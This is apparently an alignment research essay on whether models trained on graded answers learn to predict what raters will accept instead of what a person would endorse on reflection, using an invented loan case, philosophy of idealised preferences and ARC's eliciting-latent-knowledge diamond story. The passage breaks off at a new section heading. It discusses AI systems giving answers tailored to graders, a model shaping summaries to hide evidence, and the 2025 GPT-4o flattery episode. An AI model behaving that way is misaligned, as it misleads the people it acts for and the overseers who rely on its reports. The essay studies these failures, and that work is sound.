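# Models that predict what raters will accept instead of what a person would want on reflection

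## The question put to the model and the two answers it can learn

Large language models sometimes have to judge what a particular person would want if that person knew more and had thought the matter through. A daughter might ask this about her father, who can no longer speak for himself, or a software agent might need to decide it before moving money from someone's bank account. Nobody can look up the true answer, so whatever scores the model's answers during training can only give high scores to those that look right to it. The model may learn to predict what the person would want, or it may learn to predict what the scorer will accept as what the person would want. These predictions agree on most questions, and the problem arises when they differ.

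### How a model learns from graded answers

A developer first trains the model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a vast collection of writing. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how that company does this. OpenAI first has the model imitate good responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them, and adjusts the model to make responses like the highly rated ones more likely and responses like the poorly rated ones less likely.

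The *grader* is the person or system that assigns the rating. A person who judges the model's answers is a *rater*. Raters are often paid workers on outside platforms. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "preference selection" among the jobs such workers do for the company, a term that usually means picking the better of two answers.

People are slow and cost money, and reinforcement learning needs a great many ratings. So developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers in the raters' place. It is itself a language model, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, and it learns from pairs. A rater sees a prompt x and two answers, and picks one. If the rater picks y over y′, training adjusts the reward model's scores r so as to shrink a penalty, which in its usual form is

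−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and the σ term is the probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's choice. When the two answers score the same, that probability is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. When y leads by two points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the penalty falls to 0.13. The formula depends only on the texts and which answer the rater picked, not on whether the pick was correct.

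The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the process into three steps: collecting the comparisons, training the reward model on them, and optimising the language model against the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Sometimes the grader is another language model that works from written instructions. When the raters are human, there are usually many of them, and they disagree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians, describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and uneven from one annotator to the next. A reward model trained on many raters therefore learns something like their pooled verdict.

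A model can also learn its graders' blind spots. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, though some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The episode concerned flattery and is not direct evidence about questions on anyone's considered preferences. It does show that training a model on what graders like can produce behaviour the developer did not want, even when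 most of the developer's own checks find no problem.

### Why anyone would ask about reflection

Developers want an assistant to do more than what the user asks. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, tells the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, the goals behind them and the user's long-term wellbeing. It notes that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment. It considers reliance on the model acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" that form of reliance. If someone who asks for code doesn't want to learn how to write it, the model can simply provide it. Someone who has said they want to become a better programmer might not endorse that kind of reliance.

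A model that follows this guidance has to estimate what the user would endorse, even if nobody explicitly asks it to. Askell and colleagues also warn the model against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. The warning is fair, since a model that overrides a request because of a bad estimate also does harm.

There is also some reason to doubt that the request contains the answer, because people facing a new situation often have no settled preference until they think about it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on consumer and behavioural research in which prompting people to consider trade-offs, or another point of view, led them to state more stable preferences. Once models act for people, someone or something has to fill the gaps in what those people have said, and current models do this badly. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy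 in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences determine an action from cases where they do not. An agent built on such a model may do something the user never authorised and present it as the user's wish. This result concerns stated preferences, and reflective preferences leave even more to fill in.

Medicine has a detailed proposal for asking a model a similar question. When a patient can no longer decide, doctors often ask a relative to choose as the patient would have chosen, but relatives often guess wrong. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend the idea of further training a language model on one patient's own data to predict which treatment that patient would want. A prototype from another group, using somewhat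 different methods, reached an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent, on a par with or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. In a separate study outside medicine, a model with access to interviews predicted people's preferences, attitudes and values with about 85 per cent accuracy.

Both figures, though, come from comparing predictions with answers that people were able to give. Earp and colleagues concede that when a patient cannot answer, there may be nothing to compare the prediction with. She may die without answering, and if she recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before she fell ill.

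Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that such a predictor fails whether or not the patient's writings contain relevant evidence. If they do, it would be better to retrieve the passages and let the family and doctors read them, with the date and context attached. If they don't, the model fills the gap with what people in general tend to want, in a voice that resembles the patient's. Someone reading the prediction often cannot tell which has happened. The objection concerns population averages rather than graders, but the same difficulty arises with any model that answers on behalf of someone who cannot check the answer.

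### Maya's loan

In an invented case, Maya is 58, and her brother has asked her to lend him $80,000 to open a restaurant. A model has read sixty pages of her letters. The letters suggest that on reflection she would lend him the money, expecting never to get it back, because he once took care of her when she needed it and she has long wanted to repay him. The question put to the model is what Maya would want to do if she knew the restaurant's real prospects and had taken time to think it over.

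The rater who will judge the answer has not read the letters. She has a one-page summary that gives Maya's age, her savings, and the size and purpose of the loan, but not the old debt of care. The rater accepts the answer that Maya would want to keep her savings safe. She marks down the answer that Maya would lend the money and expect to lose it, because that looks reckless given the summary. Most sensible people would probably do the same if they had only that page.

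Maya is the *target person*, the one whose preference the question is about. Her *reflective endorsement* is what she would approve of after a stated process of learning and thinking, called the *reflection procedure*. That might consist of reading the restaurant's accounts, hearing an honest estimate of her chances of repayment, and taking a month to decide. Philosophers disagree about which procedure should count and whether it always yields a single answer. For now, suppose that in Maya's case it does. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses "reflective endorsement" a little differently, to mean how far a person still supports a course of events when judging it by the preferences they have ended up with. In that sense, Maya would judge some years after lending or refusing, whereas here the term refers to what she would approve of before any money moves.

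With these terms in place, here are the two things a model could have learned to do.

- An *endorsement predictor* answers with its best estimate of the target person's reflective endorsement. Asked about the loan, it answers that Maya would make it, expecting to lose the money.
- An *approval predictor* answers with what the grader would accept as the target person's reflective endorsement. Asked about the loan, it answers that Maya would want to keep her savings safe.

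The endorsement predictor can be wrong. Maya may have written the letters in a generous mood, for example, so that they give a misleading picture of her. It is still an endorsement predictor because it estimates what she would endorse. The approval predictor has the same sixty pages, but they do not affect its answer about the loan because the rater has not read them and will not judge by them.

"Approval" here means that the rater accepts an answer as an account of what Maya would want on reflection. That answer can differ from what the rater herself would prefer. Even if this rater would lend her own brother $80,000 without a second thought, she accepts "she would want to keep her savings safe" as the answer about Maya because the page in front of her supports it, so the approval predictor gives that answer. The answer can also differ from what Maya would like to hear. This week she might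 most like to hear that the restaurant will thrive and that her brother will pay her back within five years. The approval predictor would not give that answer, since the rater would never accept it as an account of what Maya wants on reflection.

A model makes *the substitution* when it is asked for the endorsement predictor's answer and gives the approval predictor's instead. If a system acts on that answer, by advising Maya or managing her money, the graders' blind spots affect what it does while it appears to be serving her. She could not easily notice this, because the answer is presented as a finding about her.

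A question on which the two predictors give different answers is a *disagreement case*. The loan is one, but most questions that anyone might ask about Maya are not:

| What would Maya want, on reflection? | Endorsement predictor | Approval predictor |
|---|---|---|
| To see the restaurant's accounts before deciding? | Yes | Yes |
| To know whether her brother already owes money elsewhere? | Yes | Yes |
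| To mortgage her house and lend him twice as much? | No | No |
| To charge him the interest a bank would charge? | No, because she thinks of the money as repaying him | No, because the rater expects easier terms within a family |
| To lend him the $80,000? | Yes, expecting to lose it | No, she would want to keep her savings safe |

On the first three questions, the letters and the one-page summary lead to the same answers, because Maya wants what most people in her position would want and the rater knows what that is. On the question about interest, the predictors reach the same answer in different ways, but the rater grades only the answer and gives both full marks. A developer could ask a model thousands of questions like these, have raters grade every reply, and still not know which predictor the training had produced.

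The same difficulty arises with plain matters of fact. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post for lay readers, describes a hypothetical model trained by marking its answers right or wrong. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check.) If the marks contain no mistakes, the rules "tell the truth" and "tell the questioner what the questioner believes to be true" fit them equally well. The two predictors likewise fit the marks equally well on the easy questions about Maya, but on the loan question the rater's mark favours the approval predictor.

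## What a person would want on reflection, and when there is a fact about it

The question of Maya's loan had a right answer only because we assumed that she would settle on one choice after reading the accounts, hearing an honest estimate and waiting a month. Without that assumption, it is less clear what an endorsement predictor is predicting, or what has gone wrong when a model predicts what raters will accept instead.

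Reflective endorsement depends on three things, so one can write it as a function:

E(person, question, procedure).

The person is the target person as she is on a given day, with her memories, loyalties and moods. The question includes the options open to her. The procedure specifies what she learns and in what order, how long she thinks, whom she talks to, and whether she is rested and calm throughout. Asking what Maya would want on reflection without naming a procedure is a little like asking how long it takes to get to Boston without saying whether you will drive or walk.

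Maya's answer to the same question can change when only the procedure changes. Under the original procedure, she lends her brother the $80,000 and expects to lose it. If she also learns that he owes $60,000 to suppliers, who will take the first money he gets, she refuses, because her savings would go to them and the restaurant would never open. If she doesn't learn about the debt, but spends a week alone with her household bills instead of a month of ordinary life, she works out what she will live on at eighty and decides to lend half. If she instead talks to her brother, he tells her he never thought she owed him for looking after her, and she keeps the money and is relieved. She reasons well in every case. Some answers stay the same under all of these procedures, such as her decision not to mortgage her house.

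More ambitious wordings don't remove the problem. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, considers the answer a person would give if she had been shown her biases, had all the knowledge in the world and could think for as long as she liked. Irving and Askell admit that it is unclear whether real people have a well-defined answer of this kind. They also expect the way of asking to matter. People may answer "do you prefer A or B?" less accurately on its own than in light of an argument.

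### What reflection adds to wanting

Reflection partly consists of sorting out desires that a person already has. In a 1971 essay reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes wanting to do something from wanting to have a desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving, to understand them better, without wanting to take the drug. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. His best-known example is an addict who wants the drug but also wants to stay off it, and who wants the desire to stay off it to win, though it always loses. Someone who inferred this man's wants from his behaviour would miss what he thinks of them. Maya is also torn, between safety and repaying her brother, and what she would approve of depends partly on which desire she sides with.

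Frankfurt was explaining what makes someone a person with a will of their own, not how to reflect well, and he allows that people can form second-order volitions without serious thought. Watson objects that a higher-order desire is just one more desire, with no special authority unless the person identifies with it too. Frankfurt's essay contains the reply that if a man wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work, he has no further question to settle. This is plausible for people who have made up their minds about themselves, but it doesn't help with people who haven't. So a model cannot find Maya's answer by searching her letters for the most high-minded thing she wrote about her own desires.

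Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, also accounts for facts the person doesn't know. He imagines a version of an actual person, A, called A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own make-up, history and circumstances. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's place. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

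Railton puts the question in this roundabout way because A+ already has all the information and wants no more for himself, but may well want A to get some. Similarly, a Maya who knew for certain that the restaurant would fail would have no use for an accountant, but she might want the real Maya to hire one.

Railton was defining what is good for a person, which is narrower than what she would approve of. As Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, such accounts usually exclude some of a person's informed desires, partly to allow for knowing self-sacrifice. Maya's loan may be an example, since she could approve of lending the money with full knowledge and still be worse off for it. If so, a model that reports what is good for her has not predicted what she would approve of.

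In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted a target for a superintelligent AI acting on behalf of all humanity. He starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A and his volition is for B, and he calls the process that gets from one to the other a dynamic. The dynamic works out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It also has them grow up among other people, because someone who made every decision in isolation would be a poor guide to anyone's wishes. In a case similar to Frankfurt's addict, Fred decides to kill a man he hates while believing that hatred is never a reason to kill. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

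Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which sets out the idea for a single person, adds that a procedure must let in arguments but exclude things that change people's minds without giving them a reason. Its example is an imagined pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the viewer's brain. In Maya's case, the restriction would also rule out a month with a gifted salesman.

Yudkowsky also offers three measures, which he calls ad hoc. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would resent getting a banana and also resent not getting one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. He thinks that someone helping a friend should keep to short distances, where the friend would readily agree once she heard the explanation. If she has heard the argument and still disagrees,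 the helper should accept her decision.

### The trouble with a fully informed adviser

Philosophers call views like Railton's "full-information accounts," and these drew two serious criticisms in the 1990s. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare two whole lives properly, the informed self must know what each is like from the inside. *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary by the writer Gwern, explains why this is difficult. If the informed self lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, she knows too much to live the later ones as the real person would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, her verdicts at different times may conflict, and there must be some way to choose between them.

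Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) makes a related point, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Unlike choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness changes a person's tastes, because each life requires and produces a different sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both lives from within would have to be so changeable that she had no character left on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubts that the adviser would have any authority. The adviser might need more empathy than the real person has just to understand the options, and the real person may then not care what she recommends. Similarly, a man who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of himself who loves chocolate wants him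 to.

The best reply to the objection about coherence is to require less knowledge of the adviser. Norlin observes that Rosati never quite proves the adviser impossible, and that her arguments apply only to theories on which the adviser knows everything about her options. They don't apply to a theory on which she knows what she is capable of knowing. Maya can read a set of accounts and think for a month without living anyone else's life. The result of a modest procedure like this is also easier to predict. Sobel mentions a common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealised person would want, and that is a serious defect in anything a model has to estimate.

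Rosati challenges the account's authority because it identifies a person with her current motives, when she may hold ideals that conflict with them. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that those ideals are among her motives. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds three of four readings of Railton's view inadequate, partly because what the adviser can reasonably want me to want is limited by what she could reliably convey to me. Maya's adviser could convey an honest estimate of the restaurant's chances, but hardly what a wholly different life would be like from the inside.

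David Enoch raises a more basic objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We make sure a watch has a good battery because there is a correct time, whatever the watch shows. But on the accounts Enoch attacks, a person's attitudes are what make things good for her, so there is no independent fact for better-informed attitudes to match. The only reason left to use them instead of her actual attitudes is that her actual attitudes give plainly wrong results in cases like Lonnie's desire for milk.

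Sobel answers that information shows the person what she is choosing. A careful taster of ice cream cleans her palate, arrives equally hungry each time and varies the order of the flavours, so that her liking responds to the ice cream rather than to lingering tastes, hunger or the order of tasting. These precautions don't assume that any flavour is the correct favourite. Sobel adds that Enoch exempts philosophers who openly set out to revise the ordinary notion of value, as many defenders of informed desire do. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

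Sobel's answer seems good enough for Maya's case, where the information is about the thing she would be paying for. But a model's task doesn't depend on whether Sobel or Enoch is right. Enoch asks whether Maya's informed approval makes the loan good for her. Someone managing her savings may want to know what she would approve of simply because the money is hers, and that is still a question about Maya even if Enoch is right. Enoch's watch is also a fair comparison for the model. What Maya would approve of doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the model can be right or wrong about it. An approval predictor is like a watch set by asking bystanders what time they think it is, because it predicts what raters will accept instead of what Maya would approve of.

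### One answer, several answers, or none

Railton worries that there may be no definite fact about what A+ would want, but he gives two reasons for hope. First, we are often confident about how a small change in belief would change a desire: if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would stop wanting to act on his craving. A large change in belief is a series of small ones, so perhaps we can extrapolate step by step to full information. Second, beliefs and desires tend to vary together, so if full information fixes all the beliefs, it may fix most of the desires. The step-by-step argument works only if the order of the steps does not affect the final desires, which Railton concedes is a big "if".

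Sometimes the way a person reflects makes no difference to what she would want. Suppose Maya would lend the money whichever page of the accounts she read first and whichever week she thought hardest. Then there is one answer, and an honest model should give it along with its confidence. If that confidence is 70 per cent, the model has limited evidence about Maya, which more letters might add to, but there is still a fact about what she would want. The charge of substitution is simplest in this case, where Maya would lend the money but the model, predicting what the rater will accept, answers that she would keep her savings.

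The procedure could include both the accounts and the talk with her brother without fixing which comes first. If she talks to him first, she learns that she owes him nothing, reads the accounts as she would read a stranger's, and keeps her money. If she reads the accounts first, she spends two weeks getting used to the idea of losing the money. By the time he tells her there is no debt, she has come to think of the money as a present and no longer needs the debt as a reason, so she lends it. The facts, the conversation and the month are the same in both cases, and she would stand by either decision afterwards.

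So there are two answers, and an honest model should report both and say what each depends on. If it has grounds for thinking that Maya, left to herself, would read the accounts first eight times in ten, it should say that too. Maya has a preference after either order, so this differs from the ties Railton allows for, in which the adviser finds several sets of wants equally appealing. It also differs somewhat from Yudkowsky's spread, which covers anything that makes the result hard to predict, including facts the predictor merely lacks, because knowing Maya better would not make the two orders lead to the same answer.

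The charge of substitution still holds, but it needs to be stated more carefully. A model that answers "she would want to keep her savings safe" gives an answer that Maya really would endorse if she talked to her brother first. Its fault is that it presents this as the only result and reached it by predicting what the rater would accept. A vaguer answer can be just as bad. If raters like balance, a model that predicts approval will say it could go either way, even though the odds are eight to two.

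In other cases the procedure changes the person who is reflecting. Suppose we ask whether Maya would want to sell her house and run the restaurant with her brother for the rest of her working life, and the procedure is for her to learn what that life is like from the inside. After ten years of it she might love the noise and the staff and find her old evenings unbearable, whereas after ten more years of those evenings she might hate the thought of a kitchen. It is hard to see why either later opinion should count as the view of Maya at 58. Rosati raises this difficulty, and Yudkowsky encounters it too. He imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want an AI to have. He wonders whether Fred as he is now would recognise any of the Freds educated enough to answer.

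Every procedure changes the person a little, even a month with some accounts, so the boundary is a matter of degree. Railton compares the problem to a measurement that disturbs the thing measured, and concludes that we should be cautious about attributing interests but not stop attributing them. One workable test might be to ask whether Maya, as she is today, would accept the person who comes out of the procedure as speaking for her. If she would not, an honest model should report that the question is underspecified and identify what is missing. The question may have an answer under a gentler procedure, such as a weekend in the kitchen and a long talk with her brother's business partner. The model can also report what Maya's present views do settle, for instance that she would want to try the work for a summer before selling anything.

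Since there is no right preference here, a model can't report the wrong one, but it can still replace its own estimate with its raters' verdict. It does this if it gives a confident yes because its raters expect one, whereas an endorsement predictor would answer that nothing about Maya settles the matter. A model can also make the opposite error. If raters reward modesty, it may learn to answer "only Maya can say" to every question, including whether she would mortgage her house, which does have a factual answer.

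Even when there is no single correct answer about what a person would want on reflection, a model can be wrong to give the answer its raters prefer. Nora is another woman of 58, and her one-page summary matches Maya's line for line, but her brother has never done anything for her. On reflection she refuses the loan, whatever order she learns things in. There is no single correct answer about Maya because hers depends on that order, so a correct report on her would be false of Nora. If an approval predictor's rater sees only the summary, the rater can't tell the two women apart. The predictor therefore gives the same report on both, and it is wrong about at least one of them.

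A system also needs a way to handle a spread of answers, or no answer. When spread and muddle are high, Yudkowsky wants an early version of his AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. He would also require much more certainty to act on a "do this" from a distant future self than to heed a "don't". Irving and Askell likewise rely on inaction as a usually safe fallback, though they grant that a driver whose brakes have failed must steer one way or the other. If Maya's brother has only until Friday to sign a lease, doing nothing amounts to refusing him, and the model should say so.

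### A reflection that usually never happens

In most cases where someone wants the answer, the reflection will not take place, for example because the lease is due or the father can no longer speak. The model has to report what would happen if the person went through the procedure, and there is no actual event to look up.

The claim still has content. Railton compares it to a claim about radioactive decay. An ideally informed physicist might give a certain rate of decay in a lump of uranium a probability of one fifth, and she would be right because of the physical facts about the uranium, not because of her opinion. In the same way, facts about Maya as she is now, such as what she remembers, whom she loves and how she takes bad news, make it true that she would lend. Her letters are evidence of those facts, whether or not anyone ever hands her the accounts. Arbital treats the answer as fixed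 for a person at a given moment, but uncertain to everybody because nobody can run the process in full.

One way to check the prediction is to give Maya the accounts and the month and then ask her. This is worth doing where possible, but the evidence it gives is limited. She can go through the procedure in only one order, and once her brother has told her that she owes him nothing, she cannot start again with the accounts as if she hadn't heard it. Railton notes that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to change the preferences one then states. Telling her the prediction makes the check less reliable still, because hearing "on reflection you would lend it" may be enough to persuade her, and her agreement is then poor evidence that the prediction was right. Her answer after the month is a proxy for what the Maya who first asked would want on reflection, and researchers scoring a model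 have to rely on proxies of this sort.

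## The human simulator, and how the case of preferences differs

Researchers also have too few true answers when they ask models about plain physical facts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains this problem with a story about a diamond. Most later discussion of models that tell their graders what the graders already believe starts from this story. The story is a good analogy for Maya's loan in only some respects.

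### The diamond in the SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It is full of sensors and machinery, which an AI operates because the building's owner doesn't know how to. The AI's core component is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the AI took those actions. People can't follow the more complicated sequences, but they can watch the predicted video and judge whether it looks good. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video people would like.

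Some sequences lead to a video of a safe diamond because the diamond is safe, and others because a thief has put a screen in front of the camera or left a fake on the pedestal. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor has to account for the screen or the fake, so its calculations must contain information about the theft that the people watching the video don't have.

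The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on easy cases, rewarding it when its answers match people's answers. For example, they could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering would be obvious to anyone watching. They hope the reporter will then answer truthfully about thefts that would fool people.

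Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* restates the predictor's picture of the world in human terms. The predictor might record what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds where the diamond is and picks the phrase that fits. The *human simulator* uses only what a person would see, the video and the list of actions, to work out what that person would conclude.

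In what follows, z is the predictor's picture of what is going on, and v is what people see. The direct translator computes T(z), where T is the translation into human terms. The human simulator computes H(v), where H is the human way of drawing conclusions, and the people who label the training cases do the same. In an easy case the diamond is where they think it is, so T(z) = H(v) and both reporters get full marks. When a thief puts up a convincing screen, z includes the theft and v does not, so the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. The developers left such cases out of training because they couldn't label them reliably, so even if the labellers never make a mistake, the developers can't tell from the scores which reporter training has produced.

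Christiano and colleagues present the human simulator as a possibility they could not rule out. They did not observe it in a model, and they do not claim that training would produce it. Their method is a game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training and a "breaker" looks for any plausible situation in which it would fail. One such situation is enough to reject the proposal.

Christiano had already drawn a similar contrast in blog posts. A model with the *intended policy* answers questions honestly and as well as it can, while a model with the *instrumental policy* gives whatever answer will score best. One of his examples is a model that has learned to predict what Alice will say next. It probably needs some picture of what she is thinking, but people training it to describe her thoughts can only reward descriptions that seem plausible to them. If asked whether Alice is happy, the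 model may give the answer it predicts the questioner will find most believable. This example is closer to Maya's case than the diamond is, because nobody can check Alice's thoughts directly.

### From the diamond to Maya

The parts of the two stories correspond as follows.

| In the SmartVault | In Maya's case |
|---|---|
| Where the diamond is | What Maya would approve of after the reflection procedure |
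| The camera's video | The one-page summary that the rater sees |
| The predictor's picture of the vault | The model's picture of Maya, drawn from sixty pages of letters |
| A clumsy theft that anyone would notice | The question whether Maya would want to see the accounts |
| A theft behind a convincing screen | The loan, because the summary leaves out the debt of care |
| Direct translator | Endorsement predictor |
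| Human simulator | Approval predictor |

A thief hides the theft from the camera on purpose, and whoever wrote Maya's summary may just have been brief, but the effect on the grading is the same. The problem is worse if the model that answers the question also writes the summary. It can then win approval by leaving out whatever would make its answer look wrong, much as the SmartVault's AI can do so by choosing actions that fool the camera.

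The last row of the table is only roughly right. A human simulator gives the conclusion a person would reach, while an approval predictor gives an answer the grader would accept, which may be one she would never have thought of. Maya's rater might give full marks to "she would lend him $10,000 and keep the rest" without having considered a smaller loan herself. The grader may also not be a person. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by replacing the human simulator with an "evaluation simulator", which answers with the best guess of whatever does the scoring.

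A human simulator isn't necessarily trying to please anyone. The blog post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that it may have learned to reason roughly as people do, without consulting the predictor. It would then fail on hard questions because it can't answer them, not because it prefers answers that look good. Either way, it gives the same wrong answer in the vault example, since ordinary human reasoning about the video won't reveal a convincing screen.

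In Maya's case, reasoning as people do and predicting the rater's approval can lead to different answers. An ordinary person who read all sixty pages would probably notice the debt of care. The rater goes wrong because she hasn't seen the letters, not because she reasons badly. So a model that reasoned as people do, but from the letters, would answer that Maya would make the loan. To give the approval predictor's answer, a model must also have learned to ignore what the rater hasn't seen, or picked up a habit with the same effect, such as answering cautiously about money whatever the letters contain.

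### Where the comparison breaks down

The diamond is either in the vault or not, but what Maya would approve of can depend on whether she reads the accounts or talks to her brother first, and on some questions nothing about her determines the answer. Friedl and colleagues assume that each question refers unambiguously to one variable that both the model and its developers recognise, and they list this assumption as a limitation. They count an answer as honest if it is the value the model considers most probable. Suppose that Maya, left to herself, would read the accounts first eight times in ten and then lend. By that definition "she would lend" is honest, although it leaves out the other two times in ten. A developer could avoid this by asking about each order separately, but only after noticing that the order matters.

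Christiano and colleagues deliberately exclude unclear questions. For a failure to count in their game, the breaker has to show that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer and knew it was wrong. In one example, people who believe that "miasma" causes flu ask a model that knows about viruses whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill. Christiano and colleagues would like the model to answer yes if the guests caught flu in the ordinary way, and no if someone poisoned them. But they would not reject a training method over such a case, because deciding what the model should answer is a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

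"What Maya would want on reflection" can be a phrase of this sort. When the accounts, the month and the order of events are fixed, the loan question is fairly close to the diamond question. Whether she would want to run a restaurant for the rest of her working life is closer to the miasma question.

The two cases also differ in how people know the answers to the easy questions. With the vault, someone can open it and look. Christiano and colleagues also suggest having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the others, then label the cases herself, since she knows what she did. Even things that nobody can observe at first may be observed later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope, one degree from where they had calculated.

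Researchers can't do any of this with a reflective endorsement. They can't plant one in a real person and then check whether raters find it. A preference question seems "easy" when raters feel sure of the answer, and they feel sure because most people would want the same thing. They are sure that Maya would want to see the accounts, and they happen to be right. But another woman might refuse to look at them because checking up on her brother would spoil the gift, and raters would be just as confident in marking that answer wrong. Training only on questions about which raters are confident therefore removes some errors but keeps the ones that raters share. Asking the person after she has reflected helps, but only within the limits already described.

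Another difference helps the model. People's opinions about where the diamond is don't help the SmartVault's predictor, because they are based on a video it already has, but a rater's opinion about Maya is evidence. The rater is a person too, with savings and perhaps a brother, so what seems sensible to her is some guide to what would seem sensible to Maya.

Suppose that one in five people who fit Maya's summary would make the loan on reflection, so that the odds are 1 to 4, and that the rater's "no" reflects this. Suppose also that letters like Maya's are ten times as likely to come from someone who would lend as from someone who wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are

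(1/4) × 10 = 2.5,

which is a probability of about 71 per cent that she would lend. An endorsement predictor can use the rater's opinion in this way, as a starting point that the letters then correct. Without the letters it would answer no, just as the rater does. An approval predictor would answer no even if the letters were a thousand times as likely to come from a lender. So the fact that a model predicted the rater's opinion on the way to its answer does not show that it made the substitution. That depends on whether evidence about Maya could have changed the answer.

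### When there is nothing to translate

The direct translator works only if the predictor already has the answer in some form. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define what a model "knows", but they list signs that it knows a fact, including that the fact has observable effects, that getting it right helps the model do well at its training task, and that some feature of the model's calculations reliably tracks it. The theft of the diamond shows all these signs, because a predictor that missed the thief would sometimes get the video wrong.

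A model may not already represent what Maya would endorse on reflection. The reflection usually doesn't happen, so its result doesn't affect any text that the model learns to predict. Her loyalty to her brother and the way she takes bad news do affect what she writes, but a model could learn both without ever combining them into an answer about the loan. A direct translator would then find only these separate facts. The model would have to work out the answer when someone asked, and its accuracy would depend on how well it can predict people changing their minds.

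Models have not been good at this so far. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. They read three Reddit comments on each topic and then answered again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, tried to predict each person's second answer from the first answer, the comments, and some facts about the person's background and personality.

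On a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the models' predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points. The models predicted that people would change their minds more often than they did, but by smaller amounts, and could not tell which comments people would find convincing. When the models also had to make up a person's first answer, they could not predict the second at all. People in the study spent a few minutes reading about public questions, not a month thinking about their own families, and the models had nothing like sixty pages of letters to work from. Letters might help a good deal, since the study found that knowing a person's actual starting view helped far more than knowing their age or personality.

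Another study suggests that a model can give the right answer when asked directly but the wrong one when it simulates people deliberating. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared six models with a real citizens' panel that considered whether to resume a construction project. Among the real citizens, support for resuming rose from 57.0 to 59.3 per cent after they received information. When the models simulated the citizens' deliberation, all six ended with a majority for halting the project. Yet all six answered correctly when asked what the real panel had recommended. The panel's decision concerned a public matter, so it may have been in the models' training data, but nobody has published the result of Maya's reflection.

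If a model has no estimate of its own, its answer about the loan does not conceal anything it knows. It can still answer a question about Maya with a prediction about the rater. A solution to ELK would only get the model to report what it knows, so it would not supply the missing estimate. The model would have to analyze the letters further or say that it doesn't know.

### ARC's way round the question

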